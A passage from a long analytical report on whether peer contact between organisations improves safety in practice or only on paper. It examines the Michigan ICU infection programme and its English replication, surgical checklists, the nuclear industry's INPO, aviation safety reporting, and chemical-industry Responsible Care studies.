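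Forty-eight of the 103 units had no baseline figures, most of them because they made the change as soon as the project started. Pronovost and colleagues estimated an even larger fall, of 85%, when they looked only at the 53 units with continuous data.

A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. All the teams wanted to join and to choose their own starting date, so the researchers could not assign units at random. They attribute the fall in infections to the programme because units started at different times, the rates kept falling, and nobody saw similar declines outside Michigan. The project has good records of which units joined and how many patients got infections, but not of how often doctors followed the five steps, because the researchers couldn't afford to watch them inserting catheters.

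### How peers may have helped

In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) argue that the programme worked mainly because it created a community of units whose members cared what the others thought of them. They call the popular account, which credits a simple checklist, a myth.

Forty units signed up after reading an invitation in the hospital association's newsletter. As word spread, others asked to join, until the project covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Dixon-Woods and colleagues attribute this growth to the pressures to conform that DiMaggio and Powell described, since a unit that stayed out would have had trouble explaining why.

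Not everyone in the units that joined believed in the project. Infection-control staff saw the infections as a problem, but many intensive care clinicians thought they were a normal part of the work. At the workshops, the leaders told the story of Josie King, an eighteen-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how much infection rates varied between units. A lower rate in a similar unit is hard to explain if infections are unavoidable.

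The workshops drew up to 500 people and later added a cocktail hour that was not in the original plan. Participants got T-shirts listing all the hospitals. Over time, the teams came to set most of the agenda for the calls, where they discussed how to deal with colleagues who refused to cooperate. They also formed an informal peer network by talking outside the official calls, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues regard these unplanned conversations as important to the result.

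Many teams posted their infection rates on the unit's noticeboard, and counting the weeks without an infection became a ritual. Although the comparisons were anonymous, some teams told others who they were to discuss the figures. Unlike the anti-money-laundering officers, a Michigan team could try another unit's idea and see its own infection rate a month later.

The calls also helped nurses correct doctors, which was the hardest part of the job. Some nurses feared getting their "heads bitten off". The leaders told them to phone the project team if a doctor insisted on skipping the steps. No nurse ever did, but nurses reported on the calls that the threat alone had worked. A few doctors phoned to complain that the programme was "fomenting revolution among nurses".

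The leaders also sometimes put pressure on units. If a unit failed to send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still didn't come, they asked the unit to leave, but no hospital withdrew.

This account is persuasive, but it was reconstructed afterwards. Two of its five authors, Goeschel and Pronovost, had led the programme. The other three worked from the original plan, interviews with the leaders and general social theory, because nobody had observed the units at the time. Dixon-Woods and colleagues call their account "well-informed hypotheses". It also can't separate the effect of the community from the effects of the cart, the nurse and the antiseptic, chlorhexidine, which kills bacteria whether or not the doctor has been to a workshop.

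### The same programme in other hospitals

A later trial included the control group that the Michigan study lacked. Researchers randomly assigned 35 hospitals in two Adventist health systems, with 45 intensive care units, to start the programme in March or October 2007. By the last three months of that year, the early group's rate had fallen from 4.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.33, while the late group's had fallen only from 2.71 to 2.16. Once the late group had adopted the programme, its rate dropped below 1.

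This trial is the best evidence that the programme itself reduces infections. The adjusted estimate is an 81% reduction, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 94%. The early group also started with a higher infection rate, so some of its fall may have been a return to normal after a bad year. And the trial compared the whole package with nothing, so it doesn't show whether contact between units added anything to the five steps.

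The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran the programme across England between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan, bringing in intensive care units in four groups at different times. Bion, Richardson and colleagues report in *‘Matching Michigan’* that 215 of the country's 223 units sent in data. In adult units the mean rate fell from 3.7 in the first group to 1.48 across all groups, close to Michigan's final figure.

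The staggered start allowed a comparison, which the Michigan design did not, between units in the programme and units still waiting to join. Infections were falling equally fast in both. Each new group began at about the infection rate the previous group had reached after joining. The decline didn't speed up after the training, and there was a parallel fall in infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend across the health service.

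England's health department had already made the main steps official policy in 2007, and hospitals faced new inspections and compulsory reporting of some other infections. In *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues cite an analysis that found catheter infections had been falling steeply since 1990. Part of Michigan's decline may therefore reflect that general trend, although the randomised trial makes it unlikely that all of it does. They also cite a comparison of deaths in 95 Michigan hospitals and 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan, but the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant.

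The English comparison also has a weakness, because the waiting units were not cut off from the programme. They knew their turn was coming, and a nurse who had been to a training day could have told a friend at another hospital what she had learned. If that happened often, the informal spread of good practice would have looked like evidence that the programme did nothing. Nobody recorded such conversations, but the English researchers' observations of contact between units suggest there weren't many.

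### Why most English units changed little

Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme. They spent about 910 hours watching people work and interviewed 98 staff. In one unit, staff said that the programme had transformed their care. In five it had strengthened what they were already doing, and in 11 it had made little difference.

The English programme had almost the same technical content as Michigan's but much less contact between participants. Each group attended two training events of a day or less, one mainly about collecting data. The organisers dropped the conference calls because few people joined them, and participants from different units did not meet again. As a result, staff in very different units all believed their own practice was normal. Participants liked hearing from their peers at the training events. A senior nurse said that it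 "has huge impact" when another consultant (a senior hospital doctor) has signed up to a change.

Clinicians also distrusted the sponsor. Some suspected that a government agency would use their infection data to shame them, although the organisers promised that the data were only for learning. Others felt insulted, and in one unit somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

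Data alone did not persuade people. The English organisers let units decide how to count infections, whereas the Michigan organisers had asked infection-control staff outside the unit for figures. Some English units dismissed a high rate as bad data, and others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to fix, even when their counting was too unreliable to show it. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, detection and reporting varied substantially during the programme, and in 2011 a group from several professions responded by starting work on a standard national surveillance system.

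The contrast with Michigan supports the idea that a peer community helps, but other differences may have contributed. English units started with about half of Michigan's mean infection rate, so they had less room to improve, and the infection-control steps were no longer new to them. One of the researchers, Julian Bion, had also been the programme's senior clinical lead. That could have biased the study towards blaming the circumstances rather than the programme, though the study did report that 11 of 17 units changed little, which reflects poorly on the programme.

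### When the checklist became a form

English units used the same checklist in very different ways. Only eight of the 17 understood that a nurse was meant to go through it while the doctor inserted the catheter, and only two always did so. Elsewhere, staff filled it in afterwards as a record. A nurse who sees during the procedure that the doctor has no gown can stop the doctor, but an hour later she can only note the missing gown, and the patient may already have an infection.

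In the transformed unit, staff had collected data and been shocked by the infection rate. A young consultant made sure that the observer was a senior nurse, who would feel more confident about interrupting. The consultants had nurses observe their insertions too, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. The checklist was a substantive practice in this unit because it gave a nurse the authority to stop a senior doctor.

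A junior doctor elsewhere described wearing only gloves to put in catheters because that was how one consultant did it, and said that arguing "makes the rest of your day miserable". A checklist won't protect patients if staff are afraid to use it. In another unit, hospital executives sent emails asking why the infection figures were late. A senior nurse said staff had gone back to "just tick boxing" and lost interest in how doctors inserted catheters.

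A unit could also follow good practice without using the checklist. The observers saw mostly good hygiene during insertions, including in the two units outside the programme, where staff had learned the steps from earlier campaigns. A researcher who counted checklists would have underrated those units.

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist has 19 items that the operating team goes through together. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* describes its first large test, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, with 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. In the Canadian province of Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, starting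 in July 2010.

Ontario hospitals adopted surgical safety checklists quickly. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), more than a third of the hospitals studied started using one in April 2010, just before reporting began. Hospitals across the province reported using a checklist in 92% of operations that spring and at least 98% from then on.

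Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced its checklist. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, or about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations, but the difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives, but the data rule out a halving of deaths like the one in the WHO study.

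The most obvious explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, usually judged whether a checklist was complete, and the ministry did not require formal team training. But Urbach and colleagues didn't observe any operations, and 97 of the hospitals had used some kind of training or special effort. They also suggest that the checklist may work less well than the earlier studies implied, because hospitals in those studies knew researchers were watching. Ontario's patients also started at lower risk, and about 60% went home the same day.

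After a hospital in the Netherlands made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only among the patients in those operations. This suggests that using the whole list may matter, but staff are probably more likely to leave boxes blank when a patient is bleeding badly, so the difference may be due to the patients' condition rather than the checklist.

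### Other hospital learning collaboratives

Michigan's project was a quality improvement collaborative, or learning collaborative, in which several organisations work on a common problem, set goals and share data. *What is quality in long covid care?* traces the idea to the 1980s, when hospitals began to borrow total quality management from Japanese carmakers. Such groups are now common, and the American programme that followed Michigan's took the approach nationwide. Berenholtz, Lubomski and colleagues (2014), in *Eliminating central line-associated bloodstream infections*, evaluated that programme by following the participating units, which makes it hard to separate the programme's effect from a general decline in infections.

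*The role of QI collaboratives in neonatology* cites one systematic review that found significant improvements in the care and outcomes that collaboratives targeted, and another that found that taking part improves staff's knowledge, teamwork and problem-solving. But weak study designs, at least in adult medicine, make it hard to draw firm conclusions or predict whether a new collaborative will work. McGowan, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?*, call the evidence mixed. They interviewed 38 people about a later set of Michigan collaboratives, chosen for its long record of improvement. This is a sensible way to learn how good collaboratives work, but it can't show how often collaboratives succeed.

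One of the more hopeful results outside rich countries comes from Kenya and Uganda, where a collaborative improved outcomes for newborn babies. It combined meetings between hospitals with training, better data and a childbirth checklist, and health workers said they valued the friendly competition. *Advancing the quality of maternal, newborn, and child healthcare* cites this result and describes a similar project in ten hospitals in Kyrgyzstan, whose staff met every six months. Eight of the ten improved. The other two had frequent changes of management, so their staff may have brought ideas back from the meetings to managers who soon left.

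The effect of peer contact becomes harder to isolate as programmes grow. *Development of the Illinois Surgical Quality Improvement Collaborative (ISQIC)* lists 21 components of a surgical collaborative that 56 Illinois hospitals formed in 2014. Surgeons and staff got forums to share experience, along with coaches, courses, comparative reports on their own results, grants and bonus payments for improvement. If patients in Illinois do better, it will be very hard to tell whether the forums helped more than the bonuses.

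## American nuclear plants and airlines

Nuclear plants and airlines have too few disasters to judge a safety change by counting them, as Michigan's intensive care units could with monthly infections. Their safety staff instead study smaller failures, such as a reactor that shuts itself down or an airliner that comes in too low. In the United States, companies in both industries tell each other about these failures through permanent organisations with secrecy rules, an arrangement much more formal than a phone call between two bank officers.

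### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict regulation, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months after the commission reported, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it, and their chief executives sit on its board.

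Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first detailed account of what followed. Before the accident, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, executives realised that a serious accident at one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. This gave them a strong reason to care whether their rivals' plants were safe in practice, since impressive paperwork would protect nobody in a meltdown. Personnel managers had no similar reason to care whether another firm's grievance procedure worked, because they worried about lawsuits against their own employers.

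The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill drew on Rees when it described INPO in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). The commission wanted a model for offshore drilling and clearly admired INPO, so its account is probably somewhat generous.

### Inspectors from other plants

INPO inspected each plant about every two years. When the oil spill commission described the system, a team had about 20 people. Roughly a third worked permanently for INPO, another third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched maintenance work and tested operators in a simulator. Their reports were not checklists, because INPO wanted to discourage box-ticking.

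The inspectors learn from these visits too. A maintenance supervisor from Illinois who spends two weeks at a plant in Georgia may see a safer way to take a pump out of service and adopt that method at their own plant. Unlike a privacy officer who hears about another company's programme at a conference, the supervisor can watch people do the job.

INPO still depends heavily on borrowed staff. In its part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports about 375 permanent and loaned employees and says it expected 650 people from the industry to join short visits in 2025. But since 2021 it has alternated full reviews, by 18 to 25 people, with smaller visits by a basic team of four. Plants with good records get the smaller teams, which saves them trouble but gives their staff less contact with outsiders.

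INPO also collects reports of problems that occur between inspections. Plants must send a first report of the most urgent events within six working days. INPO's staff look for patterns in the reports and send notices to the whole industry. Some notices only pass on information, but the more serious ones contain recommendations that every member must act on. INPO's inspectors check on site whether members have done so, whereas no inspectors checked on ethics administrators who copied a form from their mailing list.

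A nuclear plant's main generator turns steam power into electricity. Between 1999 and 2003, generator failures that interrupted production doubled, and emergency shutdowns caused by generator problems rose from about two a year to about five. In 2004 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began sending specialists to review plants' generators. It suspended the visits when performance improved, but resumed monitoring in 2016 because generator problems had returned.

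The visits may well have helped, but the numbers are very small, and better years would probably have followed a few bad ones anyway. INPO is also reporting on its own work. Still, its account describes how a problem that companies reported led to a change in what inspectors looked at.

### Grades for chief executives

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At its annual conference, usually in November, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room, without their staff, and tells them every plant's grade. In 2011 about 40% of plants had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 means the plant shuts down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

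At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that received a 1, its highest grade. One former chief nuclear officer compared the grade to an Academy Award. The executives there know exactly who is doing badly, whereas Michigan's hospitals saw each other's infection rates without names. The executives can also order repairs or lend a struggling company their own experts.

The grades also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own together, charges lower premiums to plants with top grades. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. No customer had tried to show equivalent oversight by 2011. Membership is formally voluntary, but a company that leaves could lose its insurance.

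The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both the strength of this pressure and its limits. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the company resisted for years and its response did not satisfy INPO. The plant shut only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, nobody in the industry doubted INPO's power after that.

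INPO's head, Ellis, told the oil spill commission that during INPO's first 15 years it had persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO can now take a complaint to a company's board and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether INPO can be impartial about the companies that fund it. Outsiders can't easily judge these criticisms because INPO keeps its inspection grades secret. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly otherwise, and it asks members to keep its documents out of lawsuits.

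### Fewer emergency shutdowns

A scram is a reactor's automatic shutdown when its instruments detect a possible safety problem. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, reported that unplanned automatic scrams fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). According to an NRC page, the country's roughly 104 reactors had about 50 unplanned scrams in the 2007 fiscal year, or about one per reactor every two years.

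A scram is a warning sign, and it usually harms nobody. The count of automatic scrams can also mislead, because it excludes cases where an operator notices trouble early and shuts the reactor down by hand. A stopped reactor earns nothing, so companies would have tried to prevent scrams even if they cared only about money. In 1995 the plants also ran closer to full capacity than ever before.

Better regulation could also explain the improvement in safety, since the government tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, while INPO was getting started. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* attributes the improvement to changes such as placing at least two resident inspectors at every site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately. All American nuclear companies belong to INPO and answer to the NRC, so researchers cannot study the effect of one without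 the other.

The NRC and INPO also depend on each other. The industry resisted government inspection of how companies managed their plants, and in the mid-1980s the NRC left much of this work to INPO, according to a history quoted in *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). INPO's members began to develop shared performance measures in 1980. INPO later complained that the NRC was using these measures to compare plants and put pressure on them. The NRC now uses INPO's data in its regular oversight.

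If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it must make sure that the NRC finds out. Executives at INPO's private meetings therefore know that a plant's serious problems won't stay secret from the regulator. INPO and the NRC probably each made the other more effective, though the scram figures can't show this.

Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, following an executive order to encourage new reactors. If oversight becomes lighter while INPO carries on as before, the next few years may offer a rough test of how much plants' performance depends on the NRC. Any change will be hard to interpret, though, because companies are also extending the lives of old reactors and trying to get more power out of them.

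In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said the industry had beaten its annual targets for reducing potentially serious events every year since 2020. But INPO found an adverse trend in scrams in 2024, which it linked to equipment such as transformers and the pumps and valves that feed water to the reactor system.

### A mountain near Dulles

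On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet descending towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken their clearance for the approach as permission to descend to an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots but had no regular channel for warning TWA's.

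A pilot had reported the hazard earlier, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, changed the procedure only after the crash, which killed 92 people. Pilots now had to stay at the last altitude the controller had given them until they reached a charted part of the approach. In 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and controllers at any company.

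Many airlines now have their own reporting programmes, which the FAA sponsors. A pilot who descends too early can report it and will normally avoid punishment by the airline or the FAA, unless the conduct was criminal, deliberate or involved drugs or alcohol. A committee decides what to do about each report. According to AIR, a research organisation that spent a year studying these committees, they include representatives of the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' or mechanics' union.

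Airlines also download data from aircraft to find problems that nobody reported, such as landings that were too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* explains that airline staff typically brief FAA inspectors on the trends every quarter without handing over the data. FAA and airline staff also discuss findings from the reports and flight data at Infoshare, a closed meeting held twice a year. In *InfoShare Meeting, Baltimore, MD*, Billy Nolen, then acting head of the FAA, welcomed more than 1,300 people to one of these meetings.

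Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have also pooled data in a system called ASIAS, which holds flight data from "many millions" of airline flights. Pooling helps because a dangerous mistake may be too rare for one airline to notice. If pilots misread a certain approach once in every 5,000 landings, an airline with 1,000 landings a year at that airport will see the mistake about once in five years and may blame the pilot. Ten such airlines together will see it about twice a year and may begin to suspect the chart.

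The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, uses this information to choose which hazards to address and agree on remedies. In *InfoShare Works*, the FAA describes Infoshare, ASIAS and the team as one successful model. But outsiders can seldom follow a particular hazard from start to finish, because the system removes names and keeps most details confidential.

### Why flying became safer

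Flying had become much safer before the airlines pooled any data. *Changing Business as Usual* reports 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying ten to twenty times as much. The risk per flight therefore fell by about 97% or more. Jet engines, better navigation and ground-proximity warning systems probably explain much of this.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team began in the late 1990s with the goal of cutting the risk of death by 80% in ten years. The FAA says the risk fell by 83%, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another major fatal crash. Two accidents in that time killed one passenger each.

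That is an extraordinary record, but it doesn't show how much the sharing contributed. The 2009 crash also led Congress to require more experienced pilots, and airlines kept replacing old aircraft. Comparing the airlines with operators outside the pool would not help much, because those operators fly different aircraft, often to smaller airports. The Dulles crash is the best argument for sharing, because one warning to TWA could have saved everyone on board.

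### How much of this is informal

Much of the contact in both industries is compulsory or officially organised. A nuclear company can't ignore INPO's most serious notices, and an FAA inspector sits on the committee that reads a pilot's report of his own mistake. But more than 4,000 people a year attend INPO's workshops and meetings, and a maintenance manager who meets a counterpart there can later phone him about a faulty pump without telling INPO. If such calls matter as much as the unplanned conversations in Michigan may have, the official figures leave out part of what makes the system work.

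Formal rules make it safer to share information in aviation than in banking. A pilot who files a report has a written promise of protection, whereas an anti-money-laundering officer who calls a rival bank may be breaking the law. On 28 October 2026 the FAA extended similar protection to companies that volunteer information to the US Aviation Safety Team, an umbrella group that includes the commercial team. That information will generally not be released under freedom of information law (Ryan 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order excludes information about crimes, falsification and reckless conduct, and lets the FAA publish findings without names.

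The order also covers information about whether companies carried out the safety improvements the group recommended. Companies may be more candid about delays if nobody can publish that information. But passengers, journalists and researchers will find it even harder to learn whether a recommendation changed anything in the cockpit. In the nuclear industry, INPO's inspectors at least check plants in person.

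Secrecy isn't enough to get every company to take part. Some new reactor developers have had little contact with INPO, and others are negotiating confidentiality agreements first to protect their designs. Place told Gallier that INPO had not decided what to do about reactors that the Department of Energy authorises under a pilot scheme. INPO has much less leverage over a start-up that has never joined than over an established power company, which risks its insurance if it leaves.

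### The helicopter route

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter was on a route that passed beneath the path of aircraft landing on one of the runways. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, calculated that a helicopter at the highest permitted altitude could pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

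The FAA already had evidence of the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Pilots had also described close encounters in voluntary reports. In March 2025, after the NTSB urged it to act, the FAA closed the dangerous stretch of the route to most helicopters.

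United's warning in 1974 never reached the people who needed it. In Washington, the agency that controlled the route had evidence of thousands of near misses and did not act on it, so more reports would probably not have helped. Airlines could complain about the route at Infoshare, but they had no power to move it.

The FAA has since talked with the airlines about similar routes at other airports, and plans to use AI to search the pooled data, according to *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout*. Better searches would help find hazards nobody has noticed, but it is less clear that they would speed up decisions about hazards pilots have already reported.

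INPO can take a stubborn company to its peers, its insurer or the NRC. The FAA can punish airlines, but they have no such power over it, and the NTSB can only make recommendations. In September 2026 the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 post-collision recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). In November, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), a committee found that safety gaps remained in the airspace around the airport, including an unresolved conflict over the altitude requirements for routes.

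## Studies of many firms: who adopts in name and who in fact

Every American nuclear company belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so researchers have no outsiders to compare its members with. In most industries only some firms join a safety programme, and they join at different times, so researchers can check whether the firms that joined went on to do anything differently. But studies of many firms have only formal ties, such as trade association membership, as a proxy for contact between compliance officers.

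### Hospitals and total quality management

Hospitals borrowed total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance, from carmakers. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, used surveys and archival records to study its adoption in more than 2,700 hospitals. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took on the standard version and gained legitimacy instead.

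A hospital whose laboratory results often arrive late might adopt the method early and use only the parts that help speed up the laboratory. Years later, another hospital might set up the full range of committees and training courses because well-run hospitals are by then expected to have them, whether or not its own laboratory is slow.

Westphal and colleagues measured a hospital's ties by its alliances with other hospitals and its membership of a hospital system. According to *Customization or conformity*, AcaWiki's summary of the article, they expected early adopters with more partners that had adopted to depart further from the standard version, and late adopters with more such partners to follow it more closely. The results supported this.

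A likely reason is that early partners had experience to share but no agreed model, so their advice helped a hospital decide what to change. Once a model existed, partners mostly showed a hospital what others expected of it. If so, contact between organisations at first spreads something closer to real changes in practice, and later something closer to a paperwork convention.

The ties in this study are between hospitals, though, and two boards can agree to an alliance without their quality managers ever talking. Hospitals also chose when to adopt, and early adopters probably had unusually keen managers who might have made their hospitals more efficient without the new method. A more efficient hospital isn't necessarily safer, so the study helps answer the first two of the three questions but not the third.

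### Electric utilities that joined early and late

In 1995 the US Department of Energy and the electric utilities' representatives set up Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The industry wanted to head off climate legislation. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared utilities that joined early, joined later or stayed out, over the years to 2000.

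Early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than the utilities that stayed out. Late joiners did not, and they had invested much less in environmental improvements than early joiners had. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants, so the overall average does not show the early joiners' cuts.

The early joiners were better connected to the trade association. But they were also more visible, faced more political pressure in their states and depended more on regulators, so it is hard to say how much the connection mattered. They had already made environmental efforts before joining, so they may have brought good practice into the programme and learned little from it.

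Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that the utilities that joined first were also responding to social pressure. Those utilities could have cut their emissions without joining anything, so their decision to join needs its own explanation. This differs from a common explanation of the pattern, dating from a 1983 study of civil service reform, that pioneers adopt a practice because they need it and followers adopt it because others have.

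The study classes participation as symbolic if the utility's environmental performance did not improve. This rule is sensible for a large sample but harsh on some companies. A utility that tried hard but had to burn more coal after a nuclear plant broke down would be classed with one that only wanted publicity. Utilities that joined late also had less time to show results before 2000.

Still, Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a 2004 study that found the same pattern with ISO 9000, an international quality standard. The first companies to adopt it outperformed the next ones. Late adoption therefore seems to be a reasonable warning sign, but the pattern holds for groups of firms and can't show whether any one latecomer is serious.

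### Responsible Care and pollution

Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme met often, but nobody checked their work. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created the programme in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the worst companies hurt the reputation of all the others.

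Members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain functions and staff but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this code by using less paper in the office.

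Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on embarrassment instead. It held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where leading firms could identify laggards and help or pressure them.

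This arrangement invites opportunism. Firms with poor records may join to hide among better ones, and members may adopt the codes on paper without doing the work. King and Lenox add that membership can act as insurance, because after an accident a company can say it followed accepted industry practice. The German privacy officers wanted much the same protection through their peers.

King and Lenox tested this on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Around 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox used the plants' annual reports of toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and gave a worse score to plants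 that released more.

Large firms, well-known firms, and firms that polluted more than others in the same branch were more likely to take part. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which company names and brands they recognised. Over the following years, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, with faster declines from 1990 onwards. But members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which may help explain the general progress but not why members lagged.

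A second analysis, which compares each firm with its own past, gives weaker evidence against the programme. Members still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The analysis relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their early releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but they are more confident that it didn't speed it up.

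### A second test of the pollution result

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, found a further problem with the first study. King and Lenox had estimated the size of some plants from the production changes that companies reported. Companies reported these changes so inconsistently that a 20% fall in output might be recorded as 0.8, 8 or 80.

If dirty firms join because they need help, a simple comparison of members and non-members makes the programme look bad even if it works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant they are studying. Suppose local politicians push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow is then more likely to join, because it has to do some of the work anyway. But those politicians have no say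 over Dow's plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes, the programme is a better explanation than the pressure in New Jersey.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version of the research, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher at members' plants than at equivalent plants owned by other firms. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset more than three years of the usual decline.

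The method assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana, which is a strange assumption in a study of shared good practice. If it is wrong, though, the error would mostly make Responsible Care look better than it is. A more serious problem for the method is the possibility that companies with dirty plants in one place run all their plants badly.

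The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the earlier version, with 2,735 plants, members did no better than other firms on average, and they did worse, by 7% to 9%, in only some of the calculations. Neither version found the programme's promised improvement.

An older study of 16 plants, which King and Lenox cite, may help explain why so many meetings achieved so little. It found that Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some kind of environmental programme, and that information passed more easily among them. Companies without such a programme apparently learned the least from their peers, even though they had the most to learn.

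### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists got the opposite result when they looked at accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%.

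That figure depends heavily on the statistical model. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 members' plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. Members had the higher accident rate, so the programme looks good only on the assumption that their plants would otherwise have been far more dangerous. In the model, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other firms' plants.

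The instrument this time was the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already force firms to cut these pollutants, so firms with a high share can join cheaply and benefit from the publicity. The method works only if that share has no other connection with accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that chimney scrubbers and machine guards are separate matters, under separate regulators. But plants that handle volatile chemicals may differ in other ways that affect safety, and controls for size, inspections and pollution may not capture all of these differences.

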